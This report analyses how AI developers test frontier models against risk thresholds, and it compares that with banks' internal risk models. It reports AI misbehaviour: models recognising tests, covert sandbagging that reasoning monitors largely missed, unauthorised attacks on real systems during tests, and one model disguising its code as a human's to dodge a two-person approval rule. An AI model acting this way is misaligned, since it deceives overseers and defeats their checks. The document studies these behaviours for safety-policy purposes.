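Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined a near-final version of Astra in six simulated settings. In 41.1% of runs at the second-highest level of reasoning effort, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest level, Astra did so in 50.6% of runs.

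In one of Apollo's settings, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra's rate has little sampling error, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1% to 0.3%. But Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

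More realistic tests seem to reduce the problem. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra continue them in a simulated workspace. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, a much lower rate than in Apollo's settings but higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8%. Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor. The reduction was 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, so the improvement did not come only from runs in which Astra mentioned one.

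But that check can't exclude runs in which a model recognises a test without writing that down. Anthropic says that its Mythos 5 model's awareness of being tested is significant and "not always verbalized". Researchers also disagree about how to measure this awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), from LASR Labs, finds that a prompt chosen because it reveals awareness well in one model can do little better than chance on another, so a developer that reports low awareness may have used a poor detector.

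There is also evidence that awareness of being tested matters less than these figures suggest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also describes a possible remedy from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. A developer can try this on its own models, but an outsider would need access to the model's internals.

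### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Most measurements of awareness depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI reports that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", which means its reasoning reveals less about any misbehaviour. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI gave models arbitrary rules for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra followed them in 60.9% of medium-length passages, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

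This matters most for sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. When OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, enough to bring a model below a limit of 75%. When OpenAI also told them to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

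These results show what Astra can do when told to, and OpenAI found the model less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. Monitors that also have access to a model's actions are much better at catching sabotage, but they help less with sandbagging because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as a mistake.

The loss of monitorability also weakens the evidence that Astra's behaviour improved. METR had said in June that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra then received about half as many serious flags as its predecessor. Better training may well explain the drop, but OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by judging the model's reasoning, which had become less revealing.

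### Tests that differ from real use

A small change in a test's instructions can greatly change the result. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions forbade internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). A developer that tested only the second wording would measure the risk accurately for customers who write careful instructions, but understate it for the many who don't.

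Testers can also be wrong about the conditions of their own test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. The earliest incident happened in April, but neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in late July.

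Only six of those runs led to a break-in, about one in 23,500. Anthropic runs so many tests that even this rate, which would look reassuring in a test report, was enough to harm three organisations. A developer that claims its testing is safe because its models are isolated therefore has to check that the isolation works.

The three models involved also reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. The oldest carried on. Mythos 5 considered early on that they might be real, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled incidents. But the incidents do show that a model may do harm because it wrongly thinks it is being tested, so a developer can't assume that evaluation awareness always makes behaviour look better.

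Researchers interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) doubted that test results carry over well to the real world. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, said it was very difficult to ensure that the results "actually tell us much outside of the specific settings" tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said that each step from one model to a whole system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation. But Mallen thought there was strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals, and Conrad Stosz of Transluce called evaluation results some of the industry's best evidence on safety.

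A developer can reduce the gap between test results and real use by varying the instructions and tools in its tests, then comparing its predictions with what happens after a limited release. Replaying real tasks, as OpenAI did, also helps, but only for uses similar to those tasks. OpenAI says its simulation of staff coding is better evidence about internal use than about the public release.

### Which errors make a model look safer

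Weak elicitation and uncounted refusals almost always make a model look less capable than it is. Counting cheating as failure also does this whenever the model could have completed some of those tasks without cheating. Sandbagging has the same effect, although the evidence so far comes mainly from models told to sandbag.

Differences between test and use can make the risk look either smaller or larger. Anthropic's tests left out the filters and monitoring it applies to released models, which it says would have blocked the break-ins, so the tests overstated the danger from ordinary customers. The danger from testing itself was underestimated because of a mistaken belief that the tests were isolated. A model can also score too high because it has seen the answers. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, and OpenAI suspects it partly remembered them from training.

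A developer can reasonably widen the interval around a result to allow for an error that could go either way, but if an error is known to make the model look safer, the developer has to correct the estimate or improve the test until the error is gone. Suppose the limit is 10 percentage points of uplift, and a trial finds 5, with an interval of 3 points either side. The upper end is 8, so the model passes. If differences between the trial and real use could move the result by another 3 points in either direction, and the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is about 4.2 points (√(3² + 3²)). The upper end is then 9.2, and the model still passes. But if weak elicitation brought out only two-thirds of the true uplift, the estimate should have been 7.5, and the upper end is at least 10.5, above the limit.

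### The developer's advantage

A developer is usually better placed than anyone else to find these faults. It can read the model's full reasoning, examine its internals, train versions that don't refuse, and replay its staff's work. Outsiders usually have much less access and time. Apollo could not compare Astra's awareness with GPT-5.6 Sol's because it had no access to the older model's reasoning. SecureBio had only four working days. METR says that checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing does not provide.

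The ARC-AGI-3 scores also support this argument. An independent organisation designed the official harness, and the developer noticed how much it held the model back. If a regulator had used the official score to judge what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, the developer's own analysis would have been a reason for more caution.

But OpenAI investigated because the low score puzzled it, and a higher score made its model look better. A low score on a test of biological weapons knowledge helps a company that wants to release a model, so the company has less reason to look for a mistake. OpenAI did correct for refusals in its biology tests, so a developer can resist this incentive, but outsiders need a way to tell when a developer has not.

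In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sees a similar problem with tests of behaviour. She finds it hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on the companies' alignment benchmarks. OpenAI built several of Astra's tests after it had finished training the model, so it could not have trained Astra on those tests, but it could have trained it on similar ones. Cotra considers companies' current claims too imprecise to verify, and wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the evidence. For a rule-out, that would include every set-up the developer tried, the score from each, the number of refusals and the rule for counting cheating.

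## What developers have decided near their own thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their reasoning about models close to the limits in their own policies. In three cases, OpenAI was unsure whether a model had crossed a limit and assumed that it had. Anthropic has several times concluded that a model was below a limit, although it sometimes added stricter safeguards anyway.

### When OpenAI could not rule out danger

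OpenAI's policy has two levels for each kind of risk, High and Critical. As a precaution, the company treated ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology, and GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as High in cybersecurity. It had not established that either model had reached that level. Outsiders have little reason to challenge a classification like this, because it doesn't favour the company, but they still need to check whether the safeguards work.

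GPT-6 Astra was a harder case because the level in question was Critical. A model reaches that level for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after a few days of testing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls, and kept testing.

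OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. It had built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, because it suspected that Astra had already seen the flaws in a public benchmark. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

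Outsiders can check this kind of evidence fairly easily. They can test whether an exploit works, and the people who maintain the affected software can confirm the two new flaws once OpenAI reports them. A claim that a model lacks an ability is harder to check, because the developer can show only a list of failed attempts.

The rating delayed the release but did not prevent it. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after saying that it could not rule out the Critical level. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistake customers' legitimate work for misuse, even when it is unrelated to security, and that a flagged task stops altogether if the customer is using OpenAI's programming interface.

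The evidence for the safeguards is harder to judge than the evidence for the capability. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no figure for what is sufficient. On a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten rewordings would get past Astra's refusals at least once about three times in five (1 − 0.915^10). OpenAI backs up the refusals with classifiers and account monitoring, but its announcement gives no success rate for all the layers together.

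OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems without permission. The company placed decoy targets around very difficult hacking tasks and removed the usual safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in some of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, so OpenAI's result is a poor guide to how the model behaves under other conditions.

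OpenAI exercised this caution under a fairly permissive threshold. The Berkeley threshold for cyber operations covers any model with the expertise to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, whether or not a person guides it. Astra clearly has that expertise, and some of the models that OpenAI rated only High may have had it too. When in doubt, OpenAI treated its own threshold as reached, but it justified releasing the model by pointing to safeguards rather than low capability.

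### Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, has classifiers that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes how the company compared the underlying model with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

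A model reaches CB-1 if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the world's few leading specialists, whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy one without recruiting them.

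Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, as it had earlier models. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. It also wrote that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops against an engineered fungus. Three were plant disease specialists, including two world-leading experts on the fungus or on resistance to it, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without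 AI.

Six teams are too few for a firm conclusion. If specialists and generalists were equally good with the model's help, two or more generalist teams would finish ahead of every specialist team about one time in five (4 of the 20 possible orderings). Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how far apart the two groups would have been without it. Still, the result would be surprising if the model did nothing to close the gap, since the specialists were working in their own field.

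Other results supported the same conclusion. On a test of designing RNA sequences and predicting their behaviour, Mythos 5 matched the best of 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Several specialists said the model gave them work they would otherwise have sought from a consultant.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for placing the model below the threshold. The model was good at recombining published ideas but rarely produced one that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgement, and sometimes carried out plans after finding flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams each used the model to plan a catastrophic attack. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models, but every plan had critical gaps.

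These failures matter because CB-2 requires help from start to finish, and a model that excels at sequence design but gets the production stage wrong does not replace an expert who can run the whole programme. Some of the other weaknesses that testers found, such as invented citations, count for less because Anthropic expects that better tools and prompts could fix them. Anthropic also had no laboratory test of the designs before launch, so some that looked feasible might have failed, and some that reviewers rejected might have worked.

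Two broader arguments also influenced the decision. Anthropic said that AI models tend to do worse in real work than in tests, so it gave less weight to the impressive scores. It also said that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes expertise in both science and language models. The second argument is weak for CB-2, because that threshold is about well-resourced teams, which could hire people with that expertise, as Anthropic did for its exercise.

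In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards for the public version. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that the determination depends mostly on exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. If 30% of qualified chemists would have found a way to get serious help from the model, a panel of three would include none of them about a third of the time (0.7³). The published evidence supports a judgement that the model has important weaknesses, but it is too weak to confidently rule out that the model crosses the threshold.

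### CB-2 beside the Berkeley threshold

Raman and colleagues would set the limit for these weapons much lower than CB-2. CB-1 is closer to their recommendation.

| | Berkeley limit | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of help | Substantially more useful than the internet, scientific literature and manuals | Significant help in making and using a weapon | Replaces world-leading specialists |
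| Whom it helps | Any malicious user | People with basic technical training | A well-resourced team |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Known chemical and biological weapons | New chemical and biological weapons |
| Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5 | None | Treated as reached | Not reached |

By Anthropic's own account, the model without safeguards is probably over the Berkeley limit. In Anthropic's chemical trial, seven chemists with the model got significantly more help than three who had only the internet. The comparison group was small, but Anthropic also expects the model to speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That exceeds the merely detectable gain that Raman and colleagues would allow.

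A model can be far more useful than a textbook without being able to replace the world's best virologist, so the CB-2 finding can't explain why Anthropic may release a model that the Berkeley researchers would consider intolerably risky. To justify releasing such a model, Anthropic has to show that its safeguards prevent the harm, and the evidence for this varies with the attacker.

The safeguards may well be enough against a novice using Fable 5. When a classifier detects a restricted biological topic, the user gets an answer from an older, weaker model or none at all. Anthropic also applied new classifiers to advanced biological research, even though it had judged that the model did not reach CB-2. But the card's chapter on biological risk does not give these classifiers' failure rate, so nobody outside the company can work out from that chapter how much risk remains.

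Outsiders also could not have known whether the filters were switched on everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The gap ended before Fable 5 came out and did not involve the public. But according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and finding it led the company to revise its assessment of the risk from known weapons after the fact. An ordinary engineering mistake can therefore make a developer's estimate of what its safeguards stop wrong for nearly a year.

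Anthropic claims much less protection against a government with a weapons programme. It thinks that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of accessing the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. CB-2 is mainly about such attackers. However, Anthropic does not believe that these states are prioritising such access, and it says the risk is no higher than for other models on the market.

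The first half of that answer depends on knowing what hostile governments intend. Four months earlier, Anthropic had written in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had "a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because it lacked access to restricted information. It may have learned more since, but it published nothing that would let a reader check. The second half compares Anthropic with its competitors, which doesn't make the danger small if their security is also poor.

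If the classifiers work about as well as Anthropic believes, the published evidence therefore partly justifies a looser limit than Berkeley's for public access. It does not justify a looser limit for a state that can steal the model. Anthropic called the overall risk from new weapons low, with significant uncertainty, but higher than for any of its previous models.

### Ruling out an automated researcher

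Anthropic also has limits on how much of the company's research a model can do. If AI systems could replace its scientists, progress might become too fast for anyone to manage, and the systems would have many chances to sabotage the work.

When Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, a model crossed the company's threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. Anthropic had planned to rule this out with benchmark tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not do the job. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. Anthropic then relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully automate such a job with current or near-future tools.

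Sixteen answers are thin evidence, even if they all agree. If the 16 had been a random sample, as many as 17% of staff could have held the opposite view, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/16)). Some respondents also thought that Opus 4.6 might already be close to the threshold with sufficiently powerful tools. That was plausible, because an experimental set-up had more than doubled the model's standard score on one task. Employees know the job better than outsiders do, but they work for a company that wants to release the model, and they judged it with the tools they had.

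Anthropic recognised the problem and had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. Each report would meet the standard required for a model that had crossed the threshold, so that Anthropic's compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments". This was a sensible way to handle doubt, but outsiders could read the report only after the launch. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

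Anthropic disclosed another weakness in the same card. Under time pressure, its staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing the same model and to analyse the results. Anthropic did not think this had created a significant risk, because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals. But if a future model did have such goals, it could interfere with the tests meant to reveal them.

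By June, when Anthropic assessed Mythos 5, it had changed the limit. A model now reaches it if it replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. This is a much higher bar than replacing one entry-level researcher. However, Anthropic moved part of the old concern to another threshold, which covers models that have enough access and autonomy to do serious damage if they misbehave. It believes that several of its past models would meet this second threshold. Because the second threshold makes the policy look stricter, the higher research threshold alone doesn't show that Anthropic loosened its policy overall.

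Mythos 5 beat the best human scores on all but one of the old benchmark tasks, so Anthropic stopped using them as evidence. It relied instead on its staff's daily work with the model and on the pace of progress. In 41 of 886 sampled uses, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it wrongly reported work as finished or verified. In nine, it tried to get round a block instead of stopping. In one of these nine, a rule required two people to approve code written by an AI. The model tried to record its code as a human's so that one approval would be enough, but a permission check stopped it.

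Such errors support the claim that Mythos 5 could not yet replace a senior researcher, although Anthropic did not report how often its human staff make comparable mistakes. But the same incident counts differently under different thresholds. Disguising work to avoid a review makes a model a worse researcher, which helps keep it below the threshold for automated research, but it also makes the model less trustworthy, which matters for the threshold on misbehaviour.

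Anthropic measures the pace of progress by combining many benchmarks into a single index. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview, the previous leader. Anthropic considers this a continuation of the existing trend, not an acceleration. But the 2.4-point gain is smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so the index could not reliably distinguish steady progress from a modest acceleration. Anthropic's other measures of how much AI speeds up its work are mostly confidential for competitive reasons. The company says they show much less than a doubling of the overall pace, but readers cannot verify this.

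METR also tested Mythos 5, using 38 of its hardest software tasks. It could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities, but thought the model "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. METR's view agrees with Anthropic's decision but does little to confirm it, because it drew partly on evidence that Anthropic supplied.

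When a model does not advance the frontier, Anthropic can rely on what it has already decided about a stronger one. It did this with Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise compares that model with Fable 5, which is at least as capable overall. This saves a lot of repeated testing, but a mistake about Mythos 5 would carry over to the weaker models that Anthropic compares with it.

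The margin seems to be shrinking. Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low" in its August Risk Report, but rud.is thought it did so with noticeably less conviction. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, and an unreleased internal model scored 62.8%. Anthropic's report covered events only up to 15 July, a month before publication, which he thought was a long time at the present speed of development.

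### The pledge to pause

Anthropic changed these thresholds in February 2026, soon after releasing Opus 4.6, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. It also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

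This extends the argument that restraint by one company achieves little from release to development. If Anthropic paused development while equally capable rivals continued, those rivals would still build the dangerous models, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also describes the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier company, which a pause would put at risk.

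Under the new policy, Anthropic regularly publishes a Risk Report on the danger from all its models, taking their safeguards into account. It must also publish an analysis of any new model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. When it considers the safeguards good enough to keep the risk low, it may say less about whether the model crossed a threshold. The policy therefore relies less on thresholds than before and more on the company's overall judgement of the risk.

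Dropping the pledge may have made that judgement more honest. A company that has to stop when a model crosses a threshold has a strong reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Without that obligation, it is easier to admit that a model is close, and Anthropic was unusually frank about Mythos 5. But the company is now also freer to proceed whatever it finds. It acknowledged that a determined state might well steal the model, described its protections against this as "under active development", and released the model anyway.

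Version 3.0 also distinguishes what Anthropic does alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the February report, the analysis of each weapons threat has one section on Anthropic's own safeguards and another on its recommendations for the industry. This lets Anthropic recommend more than it commits to by itself. A promise to pause is the clearest example of a commitment that a company might support for everyone but not make alone. One argument for being open about this is that when Anthropic recommends a stricter safeguard than it uses, critics can cite that recommendation instead of an outside standard to show that its practice falls short.

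### What the policies commit companies to

Anthropic is not the only developer to have loosened a policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve companies' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each policy on 65 weighted criteria and gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so that others can check them. In the third version of the study, the median overall score is 18%, and scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

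They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice from the twelve policies on each criterion.

| Part of the policy | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

In risk analysis and evaluation, a company states how much risk it will accept and how it will recognise when it has reached that level. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Their limits often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition.

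The summary of Anthropic's June card originally described the risk from misaligned models as "low", while the main text called it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary 16 days later. Readers who noticed the mismatch could not have known which was right, because the card's discussion of that risk attaches no probability to either phrase. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

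Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific over time without a clear justification. Without a record of what changed and why, an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has learned something new or made its policy easier to follow. Companies also keep a lot of discretion by writing that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate". California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but commitments worded this way are hard to violate.

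The scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written down, which may be more or less than what the companies do, and gave credit for having a commitment rather than for its quality. The scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria come from a framework that one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had helped to write. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young. A score of 17% means that a reader of the policy could not predict what the company would do when a model came close to a limit, not that the company's models are dangerous.

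A company that copied all its competitors' best practices would score 51% overall, almost three times the median. Governance has the most room for improvement. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk is zero, and only Anthropic documents a similar post, the Responsible Scaling Officer who makes its final decisions on thresholds. Copying would do much less for risk analysis, where the best practices of all twelve companies combined score only 28%. A developer that wants to defend a weaker threshold will have to look outside the AI industry for a good example.

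## What happened when banks and nuclear operators relied on their own analyses

Banks and nuclear operators can replace parts of a general rule with their own analysis if a regulator agrees. A bank can use its own models to calculate how much capital it needs, and a nuclear operator can work out how large a flood or earthquake its plant should withstand. Both industries have done this long enough for outsiders to compare the analyses with what happened afterwards.

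### How a bank sets its own risk weights

A bank lends mostly borrowed money, including its customers' deposits. Capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, and it absorbs the losses when borrowers fail to repay. More capital makes a bank safer but spreads the profits over a larger shareholder investment, so banks have a reason to hold as little as the rules allow.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees international capital rules that give each loan a risk weight. Under the standardised approach, the rulebook sets the weight. A loan to a company without a credit rating usually has a weight of 100%, so if the capital requirement is 8%, the bank needs €8 of capital for every €100 it lends. Under the Basel II rules, which took effect in 2007, a bank can instead estimate the probability that the borrower will default within a year and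 put that estimate into a formula. If the bank estimates 0.38%, the weight falls to about 65% and the capital to €5.19. The bank can use the other €2.81 to support more lending.

Regulators had a good reason to let banks rely on their own analyses. Under the older rules, every loan in a broad category required the same capital, so a bank could earn more by lending to the riskier borrowers in that category. A bank that knows its customers should be able to estimate their risk more accurately than a flat rate does, just as an AI developer may know things about its model that an outside threshold doesn't reflect.

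German supervisors required a bank to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years and that the model measured risk properly. They approved models one loan portfolio at a time, and a bank could not later move individual loans in or out. Banks also had to check each model every year and adjust it if defaults did not match the estimates. Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor California's SB 53 requires this much of AI developers before they rely on their own criteria.

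### What German banks reported

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence on how this worked. It uses data from 2008 to 2012 in the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted internal models, but they held about half the loans.

Supervisors approved portfolios for internal models gradually, so the same bank often had some loans under its internal models and others still under the standard risk weights. The bank reported default probabilities for both, but a low estimate reduced the capital it had to hold only for loans under the internal models.

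| Year | Internal-model loans: reported probability | Internal-model loans: actual defaults | Standard loans: reported probability | Standard loans: actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

The banks' default estimates were too low every year for loans where the estimates determined capital requirements, and slightly too high for their other loans. The recession explains some of the error in 2008 and 2009, since a model built on past data will miss a sudden downturn. But it can't explain why the same banks did not underestimate defaults on their other loans, or why the gap lasted through the recovery.

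The two groups of loans might also have gone to different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had loans from two banks in the same year, one under an internal model and the other still awaiting approval. Both banks were estimating the same company's risk of default, because a company that defaults on one loan generally counts as in default on all of them. The estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they determined capital. For the loan in the earlier example, correcting this would raise the capital from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09.

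Banks understated the risk most where they gained most from doing so. The capital formula is steepest for safe borrowers, so a small cut in their estimated probability of default saves a lot of capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. The reported figure required €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending, while the actual default rate would have required €6.10. In the quarter with the highest estimates, the two amounts were €13.50 and €14.30. Banks that were short of capital also reported lower probabilities than better-capitalised banks for the same company.

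Across all the internal-model loans, using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

### Why supervisors missed it

The banks may have known their estimates were too low. They charged average interest of 8.8% on loans under internal models and 7.9% on the others, which suggests they saw the first group as riskier. But Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates from repayments, and could do so for only a small part of the sample, so this evidence is weaker than the default figures.

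The low estimates could also have an innocent explanation. Suppose five banks assess the same company and each makes an honest error. The bank with the lowest risk estimate can offer the best terms, so it wins the business, and the register records only its estimate. Economists call this the winner's curse. Behn and colleagues can't exclude it, although they think the higher interest rates count against it as the main explanation. In either case, the banks had too little capital for the risk they were taking.

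The bias was mainly in new loans. The banks do not seem to have rewritten their old estimates, since the estimated default probabilities for existing customers hardly changed when a portfolio moved to an internal model. In 2009, the estimates for internal-model loans made in the first year of the new rules understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than the estimates for loans made the year before. A supervisor would have noticed a sudden cut in existing estimates much more easily than optimism about new customers.

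Supervisors also had hundreds of models to check, and they assessed them one at a time, so each assessment had few defaults to learn from. They had no data on interest rates. The researchers could see the bias because they pooled 237,985 yearly observations of loans under internal models.

The study covers company loans in one country during the first years of the new system, so the error may be larger or smaller elsewhere. But Behn and colleagues cite three studies that found the same pattern in other settings, and the European Central Bank later had to correct many banks' models. According to *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026), the central bank's review between 2016 and 2021 produced more than 5,000 findings. It raised the banks' risk-weighted assets (their total loans and other exposures, weighted by risk) by about €275 billion, or roughly 12% for the models reviewed.

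### A floor under the models

The banks were right that internal models can track risk more finely. Behn and colleagues found that approved models were slightly better than those still awaiting approval at separating future defaulters from other borrowers. So a model can rank borrowers correctly and still understate how risky they are. Arnal and Lannoo add that a uniform weight can be misleading for banks with very different businesses, and that the need for approval encourages banks to measure risk properly.

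In 2017 the Basel Committee kept internal models but limited how far they could lower a bank's capital requirements. Under the output floor, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its approved models and once with the standard weights. It must use the figure from its models or 72.5% of the standard figure, whichever is higher. In the Committee's example, a bank's models give 76 and the standard weights give 140, so the bank must use 101.5, which is 72.5% of 140.

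| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own models | 76 | 6.08 |
| With the output floor | 101.5 | 8.12 |
| Standard weights only | 140 | 11.20 |

The bank keeps about 60% of its saving. The floor works even if nobody finds the mistake in the bank's model. For a bank that made only unsecured loans with a standard weight of 100%, the floor would be €5.80 for every €100 lent. That would have closed most of the gap between €1.90 and €6.10 for the German loans with the lowest estimates. In practice, the floor applies to a bank's total, so a bank can save more than this on some loans if it saves less on others.

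The EU is phasing in the floor, which rose from 50% in 2025 to 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. The UK will phase it in from 2027 to 1 January 2030, according to KPMG. But the EU has also allowed temporary exceptions. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating the floor can give some unrated companies a standard weight of 65% instead of 100%, provided it estimates their probability of default at no more than 0.5%. In the example, this lowers the floor from €5.80 to €3.77. The exception therefore depends on the bank's own estimate, and German banks understated risk the most in this range.

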